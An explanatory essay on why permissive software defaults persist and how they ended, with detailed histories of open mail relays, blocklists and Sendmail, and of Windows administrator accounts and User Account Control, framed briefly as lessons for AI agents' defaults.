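# How permissive software defaults ended, and what could change the defaults of AI agents

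## What a permissive default is and why it lasts

A default is the setting a product has when its user hasn't chosen one. Examples include how often a word processor saves a backup, the password on a router's settings page, and which machines may connect to a database. A permissive default grants more access or authority than most users need, so safety depends on someone restricting it later. Mail servers once relayed messages for any stranger who connected, Windows made every user an administrator, databases answered queries without a password, and whole product lines of cameras and routers shipped with the same password. Each of these defaults remained in place for years after the first warnings about it.

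The problem has come back with AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a browser or email. An agent's defaults determine which files it can read, which commands it may run, and when it has to stop and ask a person.

### Fail-safe defaults

The rule against permissive defaults is older than the personal computer. In 1965 the computer scientist E. Glaser suggested that a system should deny access by default and list the conditions for allowing it, rather than allow access by default and list the people to keep out. By 1975 this rule was called fail-safe defaults and was one of eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers.

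One argument for denying access by default is that the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of its files and functions, and it is safer for those to be closed. Another is that people notice almost at once when a rule is too strict. Suppose a payroll file is open only to the people on a list, and a clerk's name is missing. The clerk cannot work and complains, and somebody corrects the list that afternoon. If the file is instead open to everyone except the people on a list, a person whose name is missing gets in. Nobody complains, because nobody's work stops, and the error can go unnoticed for years.

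Least privilege, another of the eight principles, is the rule that a program or person gets only the rights the task needs. It limits how much damage an accident can do. A program can follow the fail-safe rule and still break least privilege, for example by starting with no access and then getting access to the whole disk after one request.

The later term "secure by default" describes products that ship with the safe setting, which applies until someone deliberately relaxes it. A firewall that refuses everything its list does not permit, as Glaser wanted, has a fail-safe mechanism. Its default is still permissive if it ships with a list that permits everything.

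### Flaws, mistakes and four hard cases

A permissive default is different from a software flaw or a user's mistake. A flaw makes a program do something its makers did not intend, and a patch removes it. A program with a permissive default usually does what its manual describes. To fix it, someone has to change a setting, and the vendor has to decide to change that setting for future buyers. In the case of a user's mistake, the product was safe when it arrived and someone opened it up by accident. Vendors have some reason to blur the difference between a permissive default and a user's mistake, since calling the problem a "misconfiguration" blames the customer. If the problem would have occurred even when the customer installed the product and changed nothing, the default caused it.

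That test is harder to apply in some cases, because the answer depends on the combination of settings and on who the users are. For example, a database may ship without a password but with loopback binding, a setting under which a service accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. A stranger on the internet cannot reach it. On a developer's own laptop, the default is not permissive, because the people and programs that can reach the database are mostly ones the developer trusts anyway. On a server that forty students share, the same default is permissive, because any of them can read the data. Anyone who later opens the database to the network also removes its only protection.

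A café's guest Wi-Fi is usually open because the owner decided that customers should connect without a password. That is a choice, possibly an unwise one, rather than a permissive default. But if the owner only switched on a feature called "guest network" and the router's maker had set it to be open, the openness is a default, even though it had no effect until the feature was turned on.

A default belongs to whoever last set the value before the product reached the user, and with containers that may not be the program's developers. A container image bundles a program with the files and settings it needs to run the same way on any machine. Suppose a database's developers ship it with loopback binding. Inside a container, loopback means the container itself, so even the machine hosting the container could not connect. The person who builds the image therefore changes the setting to accept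 connections from anywhere. If the start-up instructions also open the database to the outside network, everyone who follows them has an exposed database. The developers chose a safe default, but the user received the image's permissive one, and pressure on the developers would not reach the person who set it.

The hardest of the four to classify is a prompt. A program asks to use the microphone, and the dialog has a large button for "always allow" and a small one for "only this time". The program gets nothing until the user answers, so strictly speaking this default is not permissive. Yet secure by default requires that someone relax the setting deliberately, and a person who clicks just to dismiss the dialog is hardly doing that, so the prompt fits neither term. If "always allow" is already selected, so that pressing Enter grants it, the prompt contains a permissive default. Willis (2014),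 a law professor, found the same problem with online tracking, where defaults that permit tracking are likely to be too sticky and defaults that forbid it too slippery. A website that wants the data can keep asking and can make "yes" the quicker answer.

### Why users keep what they are given

The best-known estimate of how strongly defaults influence people's choices comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 58 datasets from 55 studies. More than half of the 73,675 participants came from a single dataset. Every study compared people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual results. When the choice was yes or no, the default changed the decisions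 of about 27 people in every hundred. The results varied widely. The effect was clearly positive in 46 datasets, not significant in ten, and reversed in two.

Researchers have since disagreed about the wider evidence on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Mertens and colleagues pooled hundreds of results and found an average effect of d = 0.43, as *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports. Critics object that journals prefer striking results, so the average of published studies is too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same collection for this bias and concluded that no evidence of an effect remained. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also rejected the optimistic reading.

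Trials outside academic journals suggest that nudges have a small but real effect. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the full records of two units that test nudges for public bodies, covering 126 trials and 23 million people. Those nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals, according to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*.

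It is less clear how much of this applies to defaults, which are only one kind of nudge. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies and found signs that, if anything, large effects were underreported, though they advise caution because the results vary so widely. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the effect of defaults separately at d = 0.58, but this is based on 14 observations and has an interval of 0.17 to 1.00. It seems fair to trust the direction of the effect but distrust the figure of 0.68. Defaults are probably stronger in software than in these experiments, because a participant holding an opt-out form can at least see that there is a choice, while someone who installs a database may never learn of it.

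Direct counts of changed settings are scarce, and they disagree. The usability researcher Spool (2011), in *Do users change their settings?*, recalled asking people to send in their settings file from Microsoft Word. Several hundred did, and fewer than 5% had changed any of the 150 or more settings. Automatic saving was off in that version only because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros, and zero meant off. The programmer expected someone to supply the real defaults later, but nobody did. Users whom Spool's team interviewed had assumed that Microsoft had a reason for leaving automatic saving off.

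Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996) found nearly the opposite in *User Customization of a Word Processor*. They copied the configuration files of 101 WordPerfect users after 28 days and found that 92% had customized something, with an average of about nine changes each. The participants were registered owners who had agreed to take part, but this measurement is better documented than Spool's and makes his 5% a poor general rule. Which settings people changed is more informative than how many people changed them. Over three quarters altered the button bar, which they used all day, while 4% altered the pull-down menus. For automatic backups, which protect against a loss that may never happen, 63% kept the default interval. People adjust what gets in the way of their work, and a missing password doesn't.

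Two surveys about home routers broadly fit that reading, though both rely on what people remember doing. In *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes*, by Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2025), 60.6% of 392 people recruited through personal contacts said they mostly accept the default settings. Many of the respondents without a technical background said they did not understand the terms on the screen. Ye and colleagues estimate that 91% of the routers run on defaults. That would overstate how many are untouched, because it includes every router that a technician set up or that needed no setup, and most owners of those said they had changed the Wi-Fi password. In a British survey of 3,242 internet users, reported in ISPreview's *Survey Claims Half of UK Broadband Users Leave Routers Open to Cyberattack* (2025), 47% had changed nothing and more than 80% still had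 the factory login for the settings page.

Changing a default gets many more people to use a protection than advising them to turn it on. In the 2000s, when wireless routers shipped with a protection on, nearly every owner left it on, but when manuals and newspapers urged owners to turn it on themselves, a large share never did.

Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three reasons people keep defaults. People read a default as a recommendation, they treat it as what they already have, and keeping it takes no effort. In their data, the first two were associated with larger effects. Reading a default as a recommendation is a particular problem for security, because it leads users to trust a judgment that, as with Word's zeros, nobody may have made.

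### Why vendors ship them

If most users keep the default, the vendor's choice decides the setting for them, and vendors have ordinary reasons to choose the loose one. A buyer who has to create a password before a new camera shows a picture may call support or return the camera. Later, once other programs rely on broad access, narrowing it breaks them, and customers blame the update. Even if the vendor does change the default, the change affects only new copies, not those already in use. In the payroll example, complaints about a strict default reach the vendor in the first week, while complaints about a loose one may go to somebody else entirely.

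That last possibility is an externality, a harm that falls on people who didn't make the choice. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2001 that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does. He added that a company competing for a new market has to win over the developers who will build on its product, and that strict security gets in their way.

In an invented example, a vendor sells 100,000 cameras. With a safe default, each buyer spends two minutes setting a password, worth 50 cents of their time. Five percent of buyers call support and 1% return the camera, which costs the vendor $20 per call and $50 per return. With a permissive default, none of that happens, but criminals take over 2% of the cameras and use them to knock websites offline. Each hijacked camera costs its owner $20 in trouble and the websites $200, and one in ten affected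 owners calls support.

| Who pays | Safe default | Permissive default |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $150,000 | $4,000 |
| Camera owners | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Websites under attack | $0 | $400,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $444,000 |

The vendor gains $146,000 from the permissive default, and society as a whole loses $244,000. Warning labels would not help, because the owners also gain slightly and even a perfectly informed buyer would prefer the permissive camera. Jay Kesan and Rajiv Shah, who wrote about software defaults in the 2000s, started from the setting that informed parties would have agreed on, but made an exception where that setting harms outsiders, as it does here.

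The result depends on how many cameras criminals hijack. If they hijacked fewer than about 0.9%, the permissive default would be cheaper for everyone taken together, and a rule against it would do harm. The vendor would find the safe default cheaper if it had to pay for only a third of the damage.

### The levers

A lever is pressure that can change a default, usually by shifting a burden in that table onto someone who can make the change.

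- Incidents: a visible harm, such as a wave of break-ins, costs the vendor customers or reputation until the loose setting no longer pays.
- Refusal: other parties stop dealing with products that have the unsafe setting, so the owner loses service until it changes.
- Platform policy: the company that controls the system or store a product depends on changes the default itself, or makes the safe one a condition of entry.
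- Regulation: a legislature or agency forbids the sale of products with a given default and penalizes vendors who sell them anyway.
- Liability: the law makes the vendor pay the people whom the default harmed.
- Insurance: an insurer charges more to cover customers who run the unsafe setting, or declines to cover them.

How well each way of ending a permissive default works depends on five conditions, including how little the safe setting inconveniences most users and how few parties control the default. The methods also differ in which copies of the software they affect. Refusal and insurance act on owners, so they can affect copies already in use. Regulation and liability mostly change what the vendor ships next. Platform policy affects old copies only where the platform can update them.

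## Open mail relays: other mail servers refused their mail

An open mail relay is a mail server that accepts a message from anyone and passes it on to anyone. In the mid-1990s most mail servers did this, and the most common software did so by default. By 2002 open relays were rare among the servers that organizations published for receiving mail, though no law required the change. Much of the pressure came from the owners of other mail servers, who stopped accepting mail from open relays.

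### How relaying works

Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. A delivery has five steps.

1. A computer connects to the server and gives its own name.
2. It gives the sender's address.
3. It gives the recipient's address, which the server can accept or refuse.
4. It sends the text of the message and ends with a line that contains only a period.
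5. The server puts the message in a queue and delivers it, either to a mailbox of its own or to the recipient's server.

Relaying is the second kind of delivery in step five. Every outgoing mail server has to relay for its own users, since most of their mail goes elsewhere. An open relay also relays for strangers, and it can't check the names in the first two steps. The consultant Nick Nicholas gave an invented example at a forum held by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in April 2003. In his example, the relay accepts every line from a sender who claims to be the US president, writing from Hotmail, and orders the defense secretary to invade France.

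This openness began as a courtesy. In *History of SMTP* (2005), Strauser describes an early network with slow, unreliable connections and so few machines that their administrators could recognize one another. Messages were more likely to arrive if servers passed on mail for each other. Spamhaus, an organization that publishes lists of spam sources, writes in *The return of the open relays* (2013) that administrators also left relays open so that users could still send mail when their own server was down. Some companies kept their relays open so that sales staff could send mail from a hotel phone line without changing any settings.

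Around 1997, Cyber Promotions started sending bulk advertisements from its own servers. Administrators blocked those servers, so the company began relaying its mail through other people's. This hid where the mail came from and shifted the cost to the relays' owners. A spammer could send a 10-kilobyte message to 10,000 people by uploading the text and the list of addresses once, perhaps half a megabyte in all, over a cheap dial-up line. The relay then sent out 100 megabytes. Its owner paid for that traffic and received the angry replies, and sometimes the connection was so full that the owner's own mail could not get through.

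### Refusal by peers

Refusal by peers means that the people harmed by a permissive default stop dealing with whoever keeps it. Mail server owners have no authority over each other, so they cannot order a relay closed, but they can refuse any connection to their own servers. Once enough of them refuse, the relay owner's ordinary business mail bounces, and the person who can fix the setting bears part of the harm it causes.

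If one small company refuses mail from an open relay, it hardly matters to the relay's owner, and the company loses the wanted mail from that server along with the spam. Refusal therefore works only if many operators take part and have an easy way to agree on which servers to refuse.

At first, administrators blocked spam by typing the addresses of spamming machines into their own routers. Paul Vixie, an internet engineer, got tired of this and created the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL), a blocklist that other administrators could subscribe to. The Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS) ran it. Michael Rathbun, who worked for a telecom company, recalled at the FTC forum that subscribers were protected within half an hour of Vixie noticing a new source of spam. Post notes in *Of Black Holes and Decentralized Law Making in Cyberspace* that MAPS also listed any network that allowed open relaying.

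Most later blocklists used the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses. When a machine connects, the receiving server reverses the order of the four numbers in the machine's address, adds the blocklist's domain name and looks up the result. If DNS returns an answer, the machine is on the list and the server can refuse the mail; otherwise, delivery goes ahead. The check takes one small lookup, made before the text of the message arrives.

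Network providers could use a harsher version that blocked all traffic to a listed machine. Wallingford (1998) started a discussion about relays among network operators in June 1998. Alex Bligh, who worked at a British provider, said there that if spammers abused a customer's relay, the customer's mail server lost its connection to everyone, and the customer normally fixed the relay quickly.

A server usually got onto a relay list after spam had passed through it and it had relayed a test message from the list's operator. The owner often learned of the listing only when legitimate mail came back. Brad Patton, another panelist at the FTC forum, said the people he contacted were bewildered and did not believe so much mail had passed through their network. Once he had calmed them down, the repair took 10 or 15 minutes. The owner then asked the list's operator to remove the server's address.

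### Complaints of coercion

The most disputed list was ORBS, the Open Relay Behaviour-modification System, which Alan Brown ran from New Zealand. ORBS probed servers to see whether they would relay, though many owners had not asked it to. Allisat (1998) called its operators vigilantes and the tests an attack in *ORBS*. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected when a later list sent three test messages with forged return addresses to his site. Glass (2002) replied in *more on Champ.Mitchell* that the tests used almost no resources and did a lot of good. A network operator in InternetNews' *ORBZ Demise Resurrects Spam Debate* filtered spam for customers but thought that scanning other people's machines went too far.

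Salon (2001) reported that Brown's internet provider cut ORBS off in 1998 after complaints about the probes, and that another provider then hosted it. ORBS closed in June 2001. One popular theory, which Smith repeated from the same coverage, was that Brown closed the list rather than obey a New Zealand court order to remove two internet providers from it. Brown declined to explain the closure.

People also complained that blocking hurt those who had done nothing wrong. Some operators listed a whole block of addresses to pressure one relay's owner, so the neighbors' mail bounced too. Wallingford expected to be blocking all the address ranges of Europe and the Asia-Pacific region within about three months. In eWeek's *A Bounty on Spammers*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig granted that such "vigilantes" had pure motives but thought they had made email worse.

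Nobody has a duty to accept a stranger's mail, so refusing a server that demonstrably relays spam is easy to defend. The server's owner can confirm the problem with a single test message and get unblocked by changing one setting. The owner of a neighboring server, blocked only because its address is in the same range, has no such test or setting. Customers of a provider that uses a blocklist are also in a weak position, because the provider chose to use it and they may never learn that they lost mail.

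### The default changes

Before 1998 the widely used mail server Sendmail relayed mail for anyone unless its administrator prevented it. Its developers reversed this default in version 8.9.0, dated 19 May 1998. Sendmail's *8.9.0 Release Notes* (1998) list the new default and an option called "promiscuous_relay" that restores the old one. The release also included an option to refuse mail from any machine on the RBL. Developers of other mail servers also turned off open relaying by default in this period. Administrators of some older programs could not turn it off without an unofficial patch.

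In February 1999 the internet's standards community published advice for the makers of mail servers. Lindberg (1999), in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs*, set out a test for the third step of a delivery:

- If the recipient is in a domain that this server handles, accept.
- If the connecting machine is on the server's list of authorized machines, accept.
- Otherwise refuse.

The test ignores the name and sender's address from the first two steps because both are easy to forge. It is short and exact enough for any programmer to build and any outsider to check. But Lindberg's requirement was weaker than Sendmail's new default, because a mail server only had to "be able to" restrict relaying. A vendor could meet that requirement by shipping the feature switched off.

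IBM in effect did this with AIX, its version of the Unix operating system. AIX included recent versions of Sendmail, which were closed by default, but IBM replaced the configuration file with one that turned "promiscuous_relay" on. The San Diego Supercomputer Center found this in October 1999 while installing a machine with 1,152 processors, which would have made a very fast spam relay. The center complained at every new release, according to *AIX sendmail open relay* (Perrine, 2003). IBM replied at various times that customers should use firewalls, that users were responsible for their own configuration, and that other customers insisted on the open default. Some IBM upgrades silently overwrote the center's corrected file with the open one. Perrine made the problem public in May 2003, after IBM staff had told the center unofficially that only publicity would get it fixed.

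As with the repackaged database, the buyers never got the developers' safe default. When a blocklist operator listed an AIX server, this made the customer's mail bounce but didn't affect IBM's.

### Counting the relays

The best series of measurements comes from the Internet Mail Consortium (IMC), a trade association. Its director, Paul Hoffman, identified the servers that received mail for the domains on the consortium's mailing lists and picked 500 of them at random. A program then tried to send a message through each server to an unrelated mailbox. *Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (Hoffman, 2002) reports five runs, each with a new sample.

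| Date of test | Refused at the recipient's address | Delivered the test message |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 36.4% | 51.8% |
| July 1998 | 52.0% | 36.4% |
| July 1999 | 71.0% | 17.6% |
| January 2001 | 81.4% | 6.4% |
| August 2002 | 90.8% | 0.4% |

The last column, which counts the servers that delivered the message, is the most reliable because some servers accept a message and then discard it. In the first run, 288 servers accepted the message and 259 delivered it. In the last run, 16 accepted it and two delivered it. *Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (Hoffman, 1998) bases its headline figure of "over 55%" on the 288 servers that accepted the message in the first run.

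Open relaying also declined in British surveys. LinuxSecurity reported that the security testing firm NTA Monitor found 91% of the corporate mail servers it tested in 1997 were open to relaying, and that a later survey found 1%. The starting figure may be higher because the samples differed, since people who subscribe to mailing lists about mail standards probably look after their servers better than most.

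Counts of individual machines seem to contradict this. Spamhaus reported that the number of active open relays grew through 2001, levelled off at between 200,000 and 250,000 in 2002, and only then began to fall. At the FTC forum, Nicholas listed five blocklists that each held about 180,000 to 255,000 relays. He said most experts thought that at best half of all open relays had been found, which would put the total at about half a million. If 0.4% of mail servers were open, even 200,000 open relays would imply 50 million mail servers, which is not plausible for 2002.

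Most of the answer was already available after Hoffman's first test. *IMC Update for February, 1998* (1998) is an exchange between John Martin, Piet Beertema and Markus Stumpf on a mailing list of RIPE, a forum for European network operators. Beertema dismissed 500 servers as "peanuts", a weak objection because a random sample of that size gives a percentage to within about four points however many servers exist. Stumpf's objection was much better. Hoffman tested only the one or few machines that each domain publishes as its mail servers. But many Unix workstations also ran mail software, and a spammer can use any open relay, published or not. Stumpf expected that anyone who tested every machine at a big university would find a great many open relays behind a well-run official server.

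So the share of open servers could fall steeply among published mail hosts while the total number of open machines rose as the internet grew. The blocklist totals may be somewhat high, because machines can stay listed for a while after their owners fix them. Nicholas thought the problem was still growing in 2003, because one provider was finding 400 new relays a day. But if half of all relays were still undiscovered, many of those 400 had probably been open for years.

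### What closed them

The effects of blocklists and the new default are hard to separate because Sendmail's developers introduced blocklist support and the closed default in the same release. An administrator whose mail bounced might well have upgraded to fix the problem, and would then have received the closed default too.

Between Hoffman's first test and his second, in July 1998, the open share fell by 15 points. Sendmail 8.9.0 had come out only that May, and it seems unlikely that many administrators replaced their mail server in about two months, so most of that early fall probably came from owners who changed the settings on software they already had. The open share halved roughly once a year from January 1998 to January 2001, and the decline did not visibly speed up as the new version spread. However, five tests are too few to establish what caused the decline, and IMC subscribers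 may have upgraded unusually fast.

The reasons those owners changed their settings are less certain. Some had already suffered from abuse of their servers and didn't need a blocklist to persuade them. The evidence that refused mail persuaded the others comes mainly from people who ran or used blocklists, such as Bligh and Spamhaus. Their account is believable because it explains how owners learned of the problem. Spammers could use a relay for weeks while its owner's own mail worked normally, so the owner might not notice until a message bounced.

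The new default probably mattered more than refusal for later machines. Refusing mail gets servers fixed one at a time, after they have caused harm, and has to be repeated for each new installation. At the supercomputer center, it had to be repeated after an upgrade. With a closed default, a new server is safe from the start. By then, the safe setting also caused little inconvenience. When the FTC's moderator asked in 2003 whether anyone could offer a reasonable case for an open relay, nobody on the panel could, because traveling staff could now log in to their company's server instead.

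Governments acted too late to explain the decline. In May 2003 the FTC and its partner agencies identified 1,000 potential open relays and sent their operators a letter, in 11 languages, urging them to close the relays. A second campaign in January 2004 covered both open relays and a related problem, open proxies, and the FTC (2004) described letters to tens of thousands of owners and operators. The letters gave advice but imposed no penalty. Tillotson (2004), in *Operation 'Secure Your Server'*, asked whether the letters would go to the internet provider, which could fix the server, or to the corner shop that ran it but could not fix it.

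### Where the spam went

Closing relays clearly did not reduce the total amount of spam, which increased while they closed. Hoffman concluded in 2002 that the amount of spam had nothing to do with the number of open relays, but that goes too far, because nobody knows how much spam there would have been if the relays had stayed open. Lindberg had warned in 1999 that even if 99% of servers refused to relay, spammers would use the remaining 1% or connect directly to each recipient's server. He hoped that closing relays would at least expose spammers, so that others could block or sue them.

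Spammers also hid behind open proxies. A proxy is a program that makes connections on behalf of other computers. Around 2000, a household with one internet connection and three computers might install one so that all three could get online. Much of this software accepted connections from the whole internet by default, so a spammer could send mail through it to any mail server. Matt Sergeant of the filtering company MessageLabs said at the FTC forum that about 60% of the spam his company received in March 2003 came through open proxies. Patton's estimate was lower, with relays and proxies together accounting for 40% to 50% of the spam on his network. Steve Atkins, replying to Shafranovich (2003), in *News Article*, also saw a lot of spam coming from ordinary mail servers.

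Refusing mail worked badly against open proxies, Sergeant explained, because the proxies' owners didn't notice it. The owner of a mail relay sends mail through it, so a listing makes the owner's mail bounce. A household with an open proxy sends its mail through its internet provider's server. When a blocklist operator lists the household's address, subscribers' servers refuse spam from it, but the family's own mail still arrives. Refusing mail still protected the subscribers, but it no longer put any pressure on the person with the unsafe setting. In early 2003, Sergeant thought the number of open proxies was doubling every five or six months.

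Some proxy software developers changed their defaults when people complained, and others took no interest. FormMail, a script from about 1996 that emailed the contents of web forms, let anyone substitute a different recipient and message. Working independently of its author, a group of programmers in London wrote a free replacement that was secure by default, and by 2003 the original's download page recommended it.

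During 2003 spammers also began using computers they had infected with malware. Changing a default does not help against this, because the malware installs whatever the spammer needs. In 2005 the FTC and its partners also turned to infected home computers, writing to more than 3,000 internet providers to ask them to block a port used for email where possible and to quarantine infected machines when necessary.

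By 2005 or 2006 open relays no longer mattered much to spammers, and most of the blocklists devoted to them shut down. Some relays later came back. Spamhaus listed about 4,000 in 2012 and 2013, and spammers were finding at least 10 to 20 new ones a day. Most of the new relays came from a firewall or spam filter that an organization had placed in front of a properly closed mail server, and bad defaults in mail servers were no longer the main cause. The device passed along outside messages, which then appeared to come from its internal address. The mail server had authorized that address, so it relayed them. Other administrators had opened their servers deliberately, for a test or a move, believing spammers had stopped looking for relays. Spammers usually found these servers within days.

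## Administrator accounts on Windows: the platform's owner changed the design

The owner of an open relay had a reason to fix it once other servers refused its mail. Nobody could put the same pressure on people who used Windows as administrators, because a website or mail server can't tell what kind of account a person is using. Only Microsoft could change the default for everyone. It began to do so with Windows Vista in 2007 and, as of late 2026, has not finished.

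### What an administrator could do

Every program on Windows runs with the rights of the account that starts it. A standard user can change their own files and settings. An administrator can read and modify any part of the system, including other people's files and Windows itself, as the Microsoft engineer Russinovich explains in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*. If an administrator opens an infected attachment, the malware gets the same rights and can switch off the antivirus program. Under a standard account, it could still steal or delete that person's documents, but it would have to find a way to gain administrator rights before it could take over the machine.

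Home users had these rights largely for historical reasons. Windows 95, 98 and Me had no accounts with fewer rights, according to Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*. Windows NT, the version for businesses, did have them, and Windows XP brought NT's account system to home PCs in 2001. Because somebody had to be able to install software, XP Home created an administrator account for the computer's owner during setup, as Microsoft's *Will end users turn off Windows Vista's User Account Control feature?* describes, and most owners kept using it.

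Microsoft's *Applying the Principle of Least Privilege to User Accounts on Windows XP* advised organizations that people should always log on with limited accounts, which were safer than administrator accounts. The advice had little effect. In 2005 a Microsoft Research paper, *A Black-Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least-Privilege Incompatibilities*, described compliance with least privilege on Windows as "frighteningly low".

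One reason was that many programs didn't work under a standard account. Suppose a developer writes an accounting program that saves its settings in its own installation folder, which only administrators can write to. The developer uses an administrator account, so the program works in testing, and it works for nearly all customers because they are administrators too. A customer with a standard account gets an error message and probably blames the program or switches back to an administrator account.

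Windows had the same fault. On XP, even looking at the time zone in the control panel required administrator rights, because Windows did not distinguish the time zone from the clock, which security systems rely on. Some companies that had moved their office staff to standard accounts had to keep travelling employees on administrator accounts for this reason alone.

So users who gave up administrator rights could no longer use some programs, and developers who fixed a program to run without those rights pleased almost nobody. Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista* acknowledges that many IT departments had to make all their users administrators. Unix users, by contrast, mostly avoided working with full rights, which Microsoft's *Leaving the Administrator Behind* attributes mainly to the software available on Unix.

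### Platform policy, and the worms that prompted it

Under platform policy, the owner of a shared system can change the default for every user of the next version. Developers then have to adapt, because otherwise their programs will work badly for most of their customers. They don't need to agree among themselves, and no single developer has to go first.

Changing the default, though, brings the owner complaints about broken programs, and some customers stay on the old version. So a platform's owner will tend to act only when the unsafe default has become more harmful to it than the complaints.

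A series of worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves, raised that expense for Microsoft. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server, which Windows 2000 Server installed by default. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. The Slammer worm followed in January 2003 and Blaster in August. Blaster infected home PCs whose owners had only connected them to the internet, because Windows had a vulnerable service listening for connections.

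XP already included a firewall that could have blocked those connections, but it was normally off. Service Pack 2, a free update from August 2004, turned it on. Few home users need strangers to connect to their PC, so the firewall caused most of them little trouble, and those who ran a game server or shared files could allow an exception. The update also changed PCs that people already owned, which a new version of Windows would not have done.

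The link between the worms and the later change to accounts is less clear. Blaster attacked a service that had full rights no matter who was signed in, so a standard account would not have stopped it. Spyware and infected attachments were the threats that benefited from administrator accounts. The worms probably mattered indirectly, by making Microsoft's managers willing to break some customers' programs to improve security.

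### Two sets of rights for one person

Vista's answer was User Account Control (UAC). It relies on tokens, records that Windows attaches to each running program to show whose program it is and what it may do. For an administrator, UAC works like this:

1. At sign-in, Windows creates two tokens, one with the administrator's full rights and one with a standard user's rights.
2. Programs that the administrator opens get the standard token unless they need more.
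3. Windows checks each program's needs as it starts. Newer programs declare them in an attached file. For older installers Windows looks for clues, such as the word "setup" in the file name.
4. If the program needs full rights, Windows dims the screen and switches to a separate desktop that ordinary programs can't draw on. The prompt there shows the program's name and, if it carries a valid digital signature, its publisher.
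5. If the user clicks "Continue", Windows starts the program with the full token. Otherwise the program doesn't start.

Microsoft explained that Windows can't add rights to a program that is already running, so it has to set them when the program starts. A standard user sees a similar prompt but has to enter an administrator's password.

Microsoft also reduced how often people needed full rights. Standard users could now change the time zone, power settings and wireless keys. When older programs tried to write to protected folders, Windows redirected the files. If such a program tried to create a settings file in the Windows folder, for example, Windows put the file in the user's own folder and fetched it from there the next time, so the program worked without changing the system folder. *Windows Vista Application Development Requirements for User Account Control Compatibility* (Allen, 2007)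 set out in 71 pages what developers had to do to make their programs compatible.

### What happened to the prompts

Microsoft collected usage data from customers who agreed to send it. Fathi, the vice president in charge of the core of Windows, published the results in *User Account Control*, a post on the company's Engineering Windows 7 blog. In the data, a session lasts from logon to logoff or 24 hours, whichever is shorter.

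| Measure | Early Vista | After Service Pack 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Different programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29 |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

The number of programs and tasks causing prompts fell by 78%, which Fathi attributes to developers updating their software. That seems mostly right, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than they appear. As Fathi also points out, people install most of their software when a PC is new, so prompts get rarer as it ages even if no developer changes anything. The post also doesn't give the number of PCs behind each count, and a smaller group of PCs would contain fewer different programs.

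Microsoft was slower to fix its own software. Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts, and its components made up more of the top 50 sources of prompts as other companies' programs dropped off the list. One customer complained of having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do".

Most prompts appear just after someone has chosen to install or change something, so "yes" is usually the right answer, and even a careful user might approve nine in ten. The approval rates therefore don't prove that people clicked without reading, though Fathi worried that they did. Better evidence comes from one of Microsoft's lab studies, in which only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing the prompt. Some did not remember seeing one at all. With redesigned prompts the figure rose to 83%, so unclear wording was a large part of the problem. The study showed that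 people could understand a prompt in a test, but they might still stop reading prompts after the hundredth. With AI agents, this decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010), in *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?*, examined both accounts and prompts through a user study and interviews with 45 people who used Vista or Windows 7. All 45 worked in an administrator account. The researchers judged that 69% did not use UAC correctly, and 91% did not know the benefits of a standard account or the risks of an administrator one. Participants mostly knew only that standard accounts stopped people from doing things. The sample is small, but the result fits Microsoft's finding that about 75% of PCs outside companies had a single account with full administrator rights. Under Vista, administrators worked with fewer rights most of the time,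 but they kept using administrator accounts.

### Not a security boundary

The main objection to UAC came from Microsoft's own engineers. Russinovich called its prompts "conveniences and not security boundaries", and DeVaan said much the same in *Update on UAC* in 2009. A security boundary is a barrier that nothing may cross unless the system's rules allow it. There is one between separate user accounts, but not between a single administrator's two tokens, because they share the same personal folder and settings.

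Malware with standard rights can exploit the files and settings it shares with programs the user approves. It can wait for the user to download an unsigned installer called Setup.exe, then replace it with its own file of the same name. The user sees the prompt they expected and approves the malware. Malware can also register itself as an add-on to the window for opening files. When an approved program later opens that window, the add-on loads and gets the program's full rights.

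In *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, Russinovich replied that UAC's purpose was to change how developers wrote software. If people had needed to switch to an administrator account for every installation, most would have switched once and stayed in that account, and developers would have kept writing software for administrators. With UAC on, even administrators ran programs with standard rights, so developers could no longer assume their programs would have administrator rights.

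This was partly a rationalization. Russinovich also says that an impermeable barrier was an early goal of Vista, but Microsoft dropped it because it would have broken too many programs and been too awkward to use. Still, the data in Fathi's post support the reply fairly well. The reply also explains why Microsoft refused to add a list of trusted programs that could skip the prompt. Many users had asked for one since Vista's test version and were annoyed by the refusal, but developers would have had their installers add their programs to the list instead of fixing them.

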